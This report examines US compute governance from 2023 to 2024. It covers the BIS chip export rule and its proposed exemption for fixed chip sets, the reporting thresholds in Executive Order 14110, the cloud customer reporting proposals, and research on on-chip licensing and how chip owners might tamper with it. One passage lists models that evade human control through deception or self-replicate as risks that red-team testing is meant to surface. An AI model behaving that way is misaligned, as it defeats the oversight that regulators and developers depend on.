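This would leave part of BIS's concern unaddressed. In the preamble, BIS objected to China's use of advanced chips for both the "development and deployment" of AI models, so its concern also covered running models after training. A military user could obtain a model trained elsewhere and run many copies of it on fixed sets. The slow link would hardly matter, because the copies would not need to exchange updates.

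### Why BIS made an offer

Chipmakers could ignore Question 2 and continue to sell controlled chips where the rules allowed. But if a chipmaker developed a convincing solution, BIS might let it sell the resulting product to China and the other restricted countries without the licenses that 3A090 and 4A090 required. At the H100's 2022 price of about $34,000, one set of 256 chips would be worth about $8.7 million.

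The October rule already exempted some chips based on their design. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centers were exempt from 3A090 if they scored below 4,800. BIS expected such chips to be of little use for training large AI systems. A fixed set, by contrast, could contain H100s or even faster chips, so BIS would have to trust the limit on their connections.

This approach carried little risk for the government because a failed project would not weaken the controls. The license requirement would stay in place until BIS saw a design it trusted. A mandate would have required companies to install a mechanism before anyone had shown that it could resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time. BIS was still asking whether such a product was possible and what it would cost.

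Companies would have to take more risk. BIS wrote only that products with such a limit "could then be exempted", and it set no security standard that would guarantee approval. A chipmaker might spend years developing a fixed set and still be refused. CNAS later proposed that Commerce make advance commitments to deal with this kind of uncertainty.

NVIDIA had just lost the exemption for two chips it had designed around a BIS threshold. In December 2023, while BIS was still accepting comments, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of any company that redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that enabled Chinese AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day", as CSIS reports. A fixed set would also be designed around a threshold, although one that BIS itself had suggested.

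The exemption might also have been of limited use to exporters. It would have applied only to 3A090 and 4A090, so exporters would still have needed a license to ship a fixed set to a company on the Entity List. The separate rule on supercomputers in China could still have applied to a buyer who put many sets in one building. BIS was unsure how many commercial data centers that rule might cover and asked about it in question 7.

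Demand was also uncertain. A university or hospital might be satisfied with 256 fast chips. A growing AI company, however, could not combine several sets for a much larger training run, so it might prefer a slower foreign chip without the restriction. A chipmaker would need to estimate these sales before paying for the engineering.

In question 1, BIS asked what further rules might be necessary for customers who rent chips through the cloud, and how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was developing a model of concern. Fixed sets could help here too, since the links between them would be as slow for a customer who rented a hundred sets as for one who owned them. But the offer in question 2 gave companies no reason to install fixed sets in data centers that could already buy unrestricted chips.

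### Whether BIS created the exemption

BIS gave question 2 little publicity. Its press release for the October rule listed cloud services and guidance for chip factories among the subjects on which BIS wanted comments, but left out technical solutions. Kendler included them at the November briefing.

The original deadline for comments was December 18, 2023. BIS extended it to January 17, 2024, to give people more time to study the rule, in a Federal Register notice, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) is dated January 17, 2024.

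BIS did not have to invite comments, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) exempts rules of this kind from the usual requirement for public participation. In October 2023, it nevertheless published lengthy replies to the 43 comments it had received on the 2022 controls, which covered 78 topics. In several of these replies, it agreed to change the rule.

No known Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule gave a comparable answer to question 2 or created the exemption. BIS had its first major opportunity to do either on April 4, 2024, when it published a long list of corrections and clarifications to the October rule, on matters such as notification procedures, missing categories and incorrect cross-references. BIS wrote in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) that the clarifications answered questions from industry and others, but the highlights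 it listed did not include technical solutions.

An earlier draft of the October 2023 rule may have had a second exclusion alongside the one for chips outside data centers. One of the April corrections removed references to a "Note 4" to 3A090, which BIS said it had deleted while drafting the rule. The published Note 3 also refers to chips "excluded" under "Note 2 or 3", although Note 3 contains no exclusion of its own. BIS did not explain what the deleted note covered, and there is no evidence that it concerned fixed sets.

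BIS did return to the subject of question 3, which was how to help foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) recognize orders for restricted chips. In January 2025, it issued a rule to help foundries and chip-packaging companies comply with the controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

By February 2025, the license requirement for the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, applied worldwide, according to a correction in the Federal Register (2025). An exemption for fixed sets would then have helped chipmakers in many more markets than BIS had in mind in October 2023. But BIS is not known to have proposed one or formally rejected the idea.

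## Reporting duties for large training runs and clusters under the 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, thirteen days after BIS released the chip rule, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. BIS had just asked chipmakers whether hardware could limit training abroad, but for companies in the United States, the order relied on reporting. Developers would have to tell the government about their largest training runs, and owners would have to report their largest computing clusters.

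### What companies and cluster owners had to report

In section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defense.

Developers had to report on "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

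A company that was developing such a model, or showed an intent to, had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from intruders. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it secured them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities.

NIST was to write guidance for red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests.

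The duty to report clusters applied more widely. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power. This included cloud companies that trained no models of their own. Six weeks earlier, Jeff Alstott of RAND had recommended a similar requirement to senators, but with a far lower threshold of 10,000 advanced chips.

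### The interim thresholds

Nobody can fully measure a model's abilities before training it. The order told Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, and set interim thresholds to use until then:

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 H100s for a month |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | 100 H100s for a month |
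| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second | 100,000 H100s |

The equivalents assume 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ operations per second

At 40 percent utilization, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

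A cluster just large enough to report could therefore complete a reportable training run in about a month. The chips alone would cost about $3.4 billion at the H100's 2022 price. No known cluster was that large when Biden signed the order. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 405B on about a sixth as many chips, in a run less than half the reportable size.

The order did not specify the bit length of the operations it counted. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so 50,000 of them would reach the cluster threshold if 8-bit operations counted. The chip rule's measure avoids this ambiguity by taking bit length into account.

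The networking condition limited the duty to machines that could work together on one training run. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that each could reach every other through a chain of fast links. The threshold of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second was over 12 times the speed of the outside link on the fixed set that BIS had described two weeks earlier. A data center holding 400 fixed sets would therefore probably not have counted as a large cluster, even though their combined speed would have exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second.

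The requirement that all the machines be in a single data center left a gap. An owner with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centers would have had no reportable cluster, based on the chips' 16-bit performance, even if the two sites were connected for a single training run. The resulting model would still have required a report if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, which suits a field where small specialized models may be dangerous. But a developer could reach it with 100 H100s, far too few to require a cluster report, so the government would have depended entirely on the developer to disclose such a run.

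### The first reports, in early 2024

BIS met the 90-day deadline by issuing a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, according to a later Federal Register notice (2024). BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models, so a developer it had failed to identify would not have received it.

Three days later, the White House AI Council met to review progress on the order. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Carrier Management, 2024). Section 4.2 let Commerce require information about a model but did not authorize it to stop the model's release.

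The Department of Commerce announced in October 2024, in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), that developers had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters. The department did not name the companies or say how many had reported. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such submissions confidential, so outsiders could not compare them with the companies' public statements.

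### The cloud proposal of January 2024

A foreign developer could avoid these duties by renting American chips through the cloud. Biden therefore told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with abilities useful in cyberattacks. He relied on IEEPA, the emergency powers law, for these provisions. The order's interim definition of such models covered only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the threshold.

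The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed on January 29, 2024, combined the AI reports with an older plan. In January 2021, Donald Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and quickly switching to new ones when discovered. Under the combined proposal, providers would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, then verify the identities of those who were foreign.

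A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction with a foreign customer that resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model. The report would include:

- the customer's identity, owners and means of payment
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the main type of AI chip the customer was using
- the customer's protections for the model's weights, and any theft of weights or similar incident in the previous four years

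Resellers abroad would have to send the same information to the American provider, which would pass it on to Commerce. The provider would have to suspend service to any reseller that failed to comply and did not correct the problem.

The duty would apply when a provider had "knowledge" of the training. As in the export rules, knowledge would include awareness that the training was highly probable, which officials could infer if a provider deliberately ignored the facts. The duty would also cover indirect arrangements. For example, a US company that paid for part of its investment in a foreign developer with cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them to train a covered model.

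BIS received nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Many of the objections concerned the identity checks. In a joint letter, eleven associations, including CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, argued that hackers would give false details, and cited a presidential advisory committee that had reached a similar conclusion. They also warned that foreign customers might distrust American providers that collected personal information for the government, and asked BIS to handle the AI reports in a separate rule. Microsoft also wanted BIS to reduce the data providers would have to collect, according to Friedman (2024) in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*.

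A more basic problem was that BIS had not said which models the AI provisions covered. Its draft definition included models with "technical parameters of concern" that could help with tasks such as spreading disinformation or finding software flaws, and BIS planned to publish the exact conditions later. The i2Coalition (2024), a group of internet infrastructure companies, objected that almost any model could help a criminal in some way, even by generating phone numbers to call, so providers would have to report every foreign customer who used AI. BSA (2024), a software industry association, suggested using the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but acknowledged that this would miss powerful smaller models.

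BSA also argued that the reports would violate the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The proposal required none of these. BSA suggested instead that foreign customers report their own computing use to the US government, with providers only checking that they had done so.

The i2Coalition wrote that providers had no way of knowing when customers were training AI, and asked BIS to let them rely on customers' own certifications. This argument is partly convincing, because a provider usually cannot see a customer's code or data and would know little about thefts of the customer's weights. BSA likewise said that providers could not tell what customers were using large amounts of computing power for.

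A cloud provider knows how many chips it rents out and for how long. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, which a provider would be unlikely to miss in its billing records. BIS had asked which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training a covered model, and a rental of that size could have been one.

The industry's alternatives would have removed the main advantage of the cloud proposal, which was that someone other than the developer would report the run. Under self-certification, a foreign developer that lied to its provider would also have misled Commerce.

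### The quarterly reports proposed in September 2024

The January survey collected information once, but the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed to require these reports quarterly. Each quarter, any US company, organization or individual with a reportable training run or cluster, or plans for one in the next six months, would have to notify BIS by email. BIS would reply with questions about training, security, model weights and red-team tests, to be answered within 30 days. After reporting, companies would have to file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that they had nothing new to report.

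BIS kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and left biological models to a separate survey. It clarified that a multiply-and-add would count as two operations, as in the chip rule, and that a cluster's speed would exclude gains from "sparsity", which lets chips skip some calculations involving zeros. Training would include later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

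For clusters, BIS dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center, which would have extended reporting to clusters split between two connected buildings. It also raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which could have excluded some slower clusters that the order covered.

BIS justified the reports by citing the needs of the defense industry. If military equipment came to depend on these models, the government would need to know which companies could supply them and whether the models were reliable and secure. The government also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

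BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all of them wealthy technology firms. It wrote that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Together, the companies would spend about 5,000 hours a year answering its questions.

Industry groups objected mainly to the frequency of the reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones, while CCIA (2024) would have accepted reports once or twice a year. BIS's estimate implies about 330 hours of paperwork for each of 15 companies, which would have been a minor expense for firms able to spend billions of dollars on chips. But frequent reports create more copies of sensitive information, and BIS asked for advice on how to collect and store it safely.

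In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation asked BIS to adjust the requirements for open-source models so that the rule would not put their developers at a disadvantage.

Others supported the reports or wanted more of them. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposal and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) recommended a confidential channel for employees to report safety information and a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware. Both would have given BIS information that did not come from a company's management. The registry resembled the directory of chip owners in Shavit's scheme, although a registry alone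 records only who holds the chips, not what they do with them.

### What a record on the chip could have checked

All of these reports relied on what companies said about themselves or their customers. The Defense Production Act allows the government to check such reports by inspecting records and premises and taking sworn testimony, and lying to a federal agency can be a crime. But the September proposal set out no routine inspections, and neither proposal required on-chip verification of any of the figures.

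CNAS had suggested in January 2024 that chips could produce a signed count of their operations. This would have been most useful for training runs near the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two, so a developer could report 7 × 10²⁵ operations for a run that exceeded 10²⁶, either by honest mistake or by deliberately choosing the lower estimate. Signed counts from all the chips would make both much less likely.

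A total count of operations does not show what they were for. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 10²⁶ operations in a month whether it trains one model, trains twenty smaller ones or answers users' questions. A regulator could rule out a reportable run if the total for all of a company's chips was below the threshold. If the total was higher, the regulator would need evidence linking the operations to a particular model, such as the snapshots of weights in Shavit's scheme.

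A company with 100,000 chips could also submit counts from only 70,000 of them. The regulator would need an independent list of the chips to notice the omission, so a registry and an on-chip count would work better together than separately. Confirming a cluster's location would require inspections or some form of location verification.

Cloud providers might have benefited more. A provider could have passed on a signed total for the chips a customer rented without looking at the customer's code or data. That would have met part of the i2Coalition's objection. The conflict with the Stored Communications Act would have remained, because the total would still be information about a customer.

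Much of what the order required companies to report could not be measured on a chip. A count of operations can't show whether a company tested its model properly, left out an alarming result, protected its weights from theft or is planning another training run. The order also gave Commerce only 90 days to start collecting reports, while CNAS expected secure chips to take 18 months or more, so companies' own statements were the only source Commerce could use in time.

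### The end of the order and the survival of its threshold

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This removed the instruction behind the survey, the quarterly reports and the AI part of the cloud proposal. Trump's own 2021 order still provided a basis for the identity checks on cloud customers, but BIS is not known to have issued a final version of either proposal. A new executive order in 2026 restored government oversight of advanced models, though the Congressional Research Service describes that oversight as voluntary.

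The threshold of 10²⁶ operations outlasted the order. California adopted it in SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers that took effect in January 2026, and New York adopted it in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws use it to define the models they cover, but their main duties, including publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law restores the order's requirement to report the locations of large clusters to the government.

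California's SB 53 also adds together the operations used in separate stages of a model's training, whereas the executive order left open whether to do so. For example, a model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would count as a frontier model under SB 53, even though each stage is below the threshold.

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers more models as computing power grows. In 2024, BIS thought that virtually no model in use exceeded it, but xAI later trained Grok 4 with about five times that amount. A developer with 20,000 chips, each five times as fast as an H100, could reach the threshold in a month. Biden had told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. California and New York still start from the developer's own figure for the computing used, because neither state's law requires chips to record it.

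## How industry and researchers answered the request, January 2024

American chipmakers had the most to gain from question 2 of the October 2023 chip rule, in which BIS suggested it might exempt controlled chips from licensing if a technical limit kept them out of frontier training clusters. Their main trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US industry by revenue, discussed the idea in only three sentences of a 21-page comment. It filed the comment on January 17, 2024, the last day of the extended comment period.

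### The chip industry's warning

In "a cautionary note", the association warned that an on-chip mechanism would cost chipmakers sales as well as engineering money, because foreign buyers would avoid American products over concerns about privacy and US government monitoring of how they used the chips. It also thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could use such mechanisms to track semiconductors, since companies ship more than a trillion of them a year.

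The association was responding to "on-chip governance", a broader idea than the one BIS raised in question 2. CNAS (2024) had introduced the term nine days earlier for a range of mechanisms, including a chip that stops working without a current license. BIS had not asked about tracking in question 2, and its example, the fixed set, would need no contact with the US government and keep no record of the owner's work, so neither objection applies to it directly.

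Buyers might distrust even a fixed set, because a foreign company can't easily check that American firmware does only what the seller describes. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported in its comment that many foreign customers, including some not subject to US export rules, were already choosing non-American parts to avoid delays from rules they could not fully understand. Overseas buyers account for more than 80 percent of US chip sales, so even a small loss of trust would be expensive. The association did not estimate how much business a security feature would cost its members.

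CNAS had argued the reverse, that broad export controls drive buyers away and that on-chip mechanisms would allow narrower controls. Which effect is larger depends partly on which chips get the mechanism. Under question 2, a chipmaker could put the limit only in products for restricted countries. Buyers in those countries would choose between a fixed set and a chip they might never get a license for. The association's warning applies more strongly to the CNAS plan, which would have put a security module in every high-performance data center AI chip, including those for customers in Europe and Japan.

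The association also had reason to doubt that an exemption would be very useful, although it did not connect this to question 2. It called the advance notifications that BIS required for some less powerful chips "effectively a new license requirement" and complained that BIS had published the rule before setting up a way to file them. It suggested that BIS review a product and its buyer once and then perhaps let the company report annually, much as BIS already did for encryption products. A one-time product review would also have suited fixed sets, because a chipmaker could have had a design approved before mass-producing it.

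### How many chips there would be to track

The association's figure of a trillion covers every kind of semiconductor, including the cheap parts in cars and household appliances. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. Out of a trillion, that would be at most

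10¹² × 0.0000025 = 2.5 million chips

This is one chip in 400,000. If manufacturers had sold all of them in sets of 256, there would have been fewer than 10,000 sets.

The number of controlled chips was somewhat higher, because 3A090 also covered the most powerful gaming chips, which are sold to the public in stores. The association asked BIS to exclude chips sold at retail, arguing that nobody could control them effectively. This argument is reasonable for gaming chips, but not for a product that costs as much as a car.

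Tracking a few million chips could still be difficult. One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to respond to messages from several servers in known places. In 2025, researchers were still unsure whether such methods could work for millions of AI chips. That depends on how accurate the measurements are and how well the chips resist tampering, not on the trillion other semiconductors.

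### The Future of Life Institute's case for hardware rules

Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to BIS*, answered question 2 on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. They welcomed the request and recommended a pilot program. They expected smuggling to grow as BIS widened its controls, and argued that a rule built into the hardware would be harder to evade. They said BIS could also regulate what people do with chips instead of which country they are in. It could then relax restrictions on Chinese customers who posed little risk, which they argued would help American firms compete.

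For this to work, the hardware has to distinguish harmless uses from dangerous ones. A fixed set can't do that, because it only limits how many chips work closely together.

Chaudhry and Klein expected little resistance over cost or privacy. They wrote that H100s, A100s and Google's TPUs already had some form of security module to store keys, and that the H100 also had a secure enclave, which blocks access to chosen parts of its memory, so chipmakers would not need expensive design changes. The chip industry's comment suggests that Chaudhry and Klein were too optimistic about privacy. They may also have underestimated the engineering needed to secure a chip against its own owner.

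Their main evidence was the institute's demonstration with Mithril Security, which was designed for two parties that do not fully trust each other: a custodian that owns a powerful AI model and a borrower that wants to run it on its own computers. Ordinarily, the custodian would have to hand over the model's weights, and the borrower could copy them without the custodian finding out.

In the demonstration, the model runs inside a secure enclave on the borrower's Intel processor, so the borrower can use the model but can't read its weights. The custodian receives a reliable measure of how much computing the borrower does with the model, and has an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. Chaudhry and Klein suggested that the United States could lease advanced models to allies this way, without seeing the allies' data or letting them take the models.

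They acknowledged that the system might not be ready for use. It ran on general-purpose processors, which are slow at this kind of work, and still needed protection against certain hardware attacks. They expected a version to work on AI chips, which have similar security features.

The demonstration also addressed a different problem from question 2. It protects one model but leaves the borrower free to use the same processor to train or run any other. The custodian can withhold the weights until it is satisfied that the enclave is genuine. An export agency lacks that advantage, because a smuggler with an ordinary AI chip already has everything needed to use it.

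The institute's plans for future projects came closer to what BIS wanted. A chip could require remote approval to work if it detected it was in a cluster above a certain size or connection speed. An authority could also ration the computing available for large training runs, which by law would need a license and monitoring. Such an authority could approve some large clusters and refuse others, whereas a fixed set has the same limit for every owner. But the chips would need outside permission, and the monitoring would be close to what the chip industry said buyers feared. Chaudhry and Klein described these ideas in a paragraph without providing a design.

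They asked BIS to consider requiring secure enclaves on advanced chips, instead of accepting the simpler security modules. This went beyond the voluntary offer in question 2. They also asked BIS to help chipmakers and outside experts audit, test and improve the security of existing hardware. The audits and tests would have given BIS some of the evidence it needed to judge whether a design was hard to circumvent.

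### RAND's fixed set

RAND published the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) on January 18, the day after the comment period ended. Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues took its subtitle from the heading of question 2. RAND's page for the 81-page paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes two mechanisms for limiting the use of powerful American-designed chips. The paper analyzes threats to such mechanisms, ways to attack them and possible protections. RAND is not known to have submitted it to BIS as a comment, but the subtitle leaves little doubt that it was a response to the question.

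One of the two mechanisms was the fixed set. Kulp and other researchers later credited the RAND paper with introducing the concept, although BIS had described the same arrangement three months before that paper. Their 2025 paper, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describes a manufacturer authorizing each chip in advance to connect only to the others in its set. The chips check for unauthorized changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

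This is stricter than BIS's example, in which a device would only refuse the connection. An owner who attacked the stricter version and failed could lose very expensive chips, but an honest owner could also lose the use of a set through a badly handled repair.

Both versions leave open which component should enforce the limit. Cluster management software has detailed information about the cluster's layout, but an owner might be able to tamper with the software easily. A network card or switch would be more secure, but it has information only about the devices directly connected to it.

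One possible solution is to encrypt all the data that leaves an AI chip and give the keys only to the chips that may receive it. The H100 already had hardware to encrypt traffic to the server's main processor, but it would probably have needed more hardware to encrypt traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between AI chips. A chipmaker that wanted to sell a set of chips restricted this way would therefore have had to wait for a new generation or use a weaker check, such as requiring devices to prove their identity at random times.

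### Licenses that run out with use

RAND's other mechanism, offline licensing, limits how much work a chip can do under each digital license, rather than how many chips an owner connects. The chip measures its work and, once it has used up the allowance, shuts down or slows down until the owner loads a new license. The CNAS operating license is similar, but it expires after a period of time rather than an amount of work.

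The distinction is not sharp in practice. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) credits offline licensing to both CNAS and RAND and develops a simple version that counts clock cycles. These are the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, so counting them comes close to measuring time.

Kulp and colleagues considered many other things a chip could meter. Each corresponds to a different kind of work:

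| What the chip meters | Work that a limit would affect |
|---|---|
| Floating-point arithmetic | High-accuracy matrix calculations |
| Integer arithmetic | High-speed matrix calculations |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling weights, intermediate results and training data |
| Data sent directly to other AI chips | Training or running a model on several chips |
| Data sent through the server's main processor | Saving copies of a model, loading data, training on several chips |
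| Energy or clock cycles | All use of the chip |

A license that metered data sent between chips would come closest to BIS's aim. It could allow almost unlimited work on a single chip while limiting the data exchange that a large training run needs. It could also restrict running the largest models, which have to be split across several chips. A fixed set of 256 chips would do little to prevent people from running those models.

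In Petrie's design, a license is a small file that contains a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a license number. The regulator signs it digitally. Before accepting a license, the chip checks that:

- the signature is genuine
- the license is for that chip
- its number is higher than that of any license the chip has already used

The owner therefore can't forge a license, copy it to another chip or use it twice. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can email the chip's identity to the regulator and load the license by hand.

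Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the license would last just under a week. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about ten such licenses for each of its 16,384 chips, or more than 160,000 in all. A computer could issue them automatically for an approved owner.

Storage on the chip is a tighter constraint. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in tiny fuses that nobody can reset, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse, weekly licenses would use about 260 fuses in five years and monthly licenses would use 60. Longer licenses would save fuses, but they could also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for longer.

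According to Petrie, Kulp and colleagues had also noted that a chip would lose the rest of its allowance if its owner turned it off. To keep the allowance, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but its owner could not.

### Tampering, cost and development time

Petrie, citing the RAND paper, gives priority to attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. A laboratory that spends a month defeating one chip gains little if it has to start again on the next.

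By this standard, the fixed set has a serious weakness. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, an owner might need to defeat only a few devices to bridge separate sets. Chips training copies of a model on different data can average their updates before sharing them, so a few bridges could carry the results for many chips. With offline licensing, the owner would generally have to tamper with every chip. Training methods that need little communication would also weaken a fixed set more than a license, because a licensed chip measures its own work wherever the other chips are.

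Licensing has other weak points that could affect all chips at once. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could produce valid licenses for every chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. A flaw in one signed version of the firmware would also let owners bypass the licenses on any chip they had not yet updated.

An owner could also tamper with the meter so that the chip undercounts its work. Kulp and colleagues suggested taking several different measurements and checking that they agree. Petrie added that a mismatch must carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current license, because otherwise the owner could keep trying.

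A critical post on the blog struct (2024) compared the RAND and CNAS proposals to DRM, the copy protection on films and games. The comparison is apt because both have to work on equipment held by someone who may want to break them. A successful attack on DRM can spread quickly if others can copy it as software, but an attack that requires opening each chip would spread much more slowly.

Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a firmware-only version of offline licensing would take about three months to develop as a proof of concept and six in a more robust form. In the best case, chipmakers could install it within a year, including on chips already sold. He thought it would probably be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware would not need to identify what kind of work the chip was doing. A more secure version in hardware would take two to four years.

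He called these development times rough estimates because he had no access to the chips' detailed designs. The firmware version would also remain vulnerable to physical attacks. It might stop a company that wanted to quickly start using a few thousand smuggled chips, but BIS could not have relied on it against a government laboratory.

The published replies contained very little about cost. Chaudhry and Klein wrote that the cost would not be serious, and the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that lost sales would far exceed it, but neither gave a figure. In 2025, Kulp and other researchers still listed cost among the challenges needing further work.

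### Who left question 2 alone

Several organizations with a close interest in AI chips commented on other parts of the rule. SIIA, which has more than 400 members, including software companies and online platforms, answered questions 1, 4, 5 and 6 in its *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024). On question 1, about cloud computing, SIIA argued that providers can't see what their customers are training, an argument other industry groups later made about the cloud proposal. SIIA did not suggest fixed sets as a way around this.

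Georgetown's CSET also focused on cloud access. Its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* advised BIS not to restrict American companies from providing computing power to Chinese customers. CSET thought BIS had already addressed the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies' data centers outside China, by controlling sales to companies headquartered in China.

More surprisingly, question 2 was not among the three subjects of CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), dated six weeks after *Secure, Governable Chips*. The comment drew on earlier smuggling research by Tim Fist, a co-author of that report. To catch smugglers, CNAS recommended a chip registry and random inspections, neither of which requires changing the chips. It also asked BIS for a clearer overall strategy and discussed how to define a data center chip.

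According to CNAS's comment, leading specialized models, such as those that write code or predict protein sequences, take only tens to hundreds of controlled chips to train. Many of them could therefore be trained on a single set of 256, which counts against BIS's example. CNAS expected such models to become increasingly relevant to the military and surveillance uses that BIS wanted to prevent.

None of these organizations offered BIS a product. The official docket may contain a proposal that a chipmaker, cloud company or university did not publish elsewhere, and a company could also have approached BIS privately. But in 2025, when Kulp and other researchers reviewed earlier work on limiting cluster size, they cited only the RAND paper and one by Petrie and colleagues. They still did not know how large a fixed set of chips should be, how slow its outside link should be, or whether a manufacturer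 could replace a broken chip securely.

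## Compute oversight in congressional frameworks and bills, 2023–2024

A president could end the reporting duties in Biden's executive order at any time, but Congress could have made them permanent. Senators had begun outlining a law on advanced AI before Biden signed the order. Between September 2023 and December 2024, two groups of senators proposed federal oversight of the most capable models, and members of the House introduced bills on exporting AI systems and on foreign customers' use of American chips through the cloud. None of these proposals would have required on-chip governance mechanisms.

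### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In September 2023 they released a framework for an AI act, which Blumenthal's office published as a short outline.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposed an independent oversight body to license AI developers. A company would have to register if it developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, it would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general also enforce the rules. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company responsible.

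Senators Hawley and Blumenthal set no compute threshold in their framework. A single threshold would not have suited the plan, because it covered both facial-recognition models and models like GPT-4, which take far more computing to train. The senators also did not specify whether a company would need a license before training a model or only before releasing it. The Center for AI Policy supported the plan in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* but wrote that a bill would need specific criteria for which systems required a license.

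The senators mentioned hardware only in the part on national security, where they urged Congress to use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries, and countries that commit gross human rights violations. BIS already restricted chip sales to China, but controls on models would have been new.

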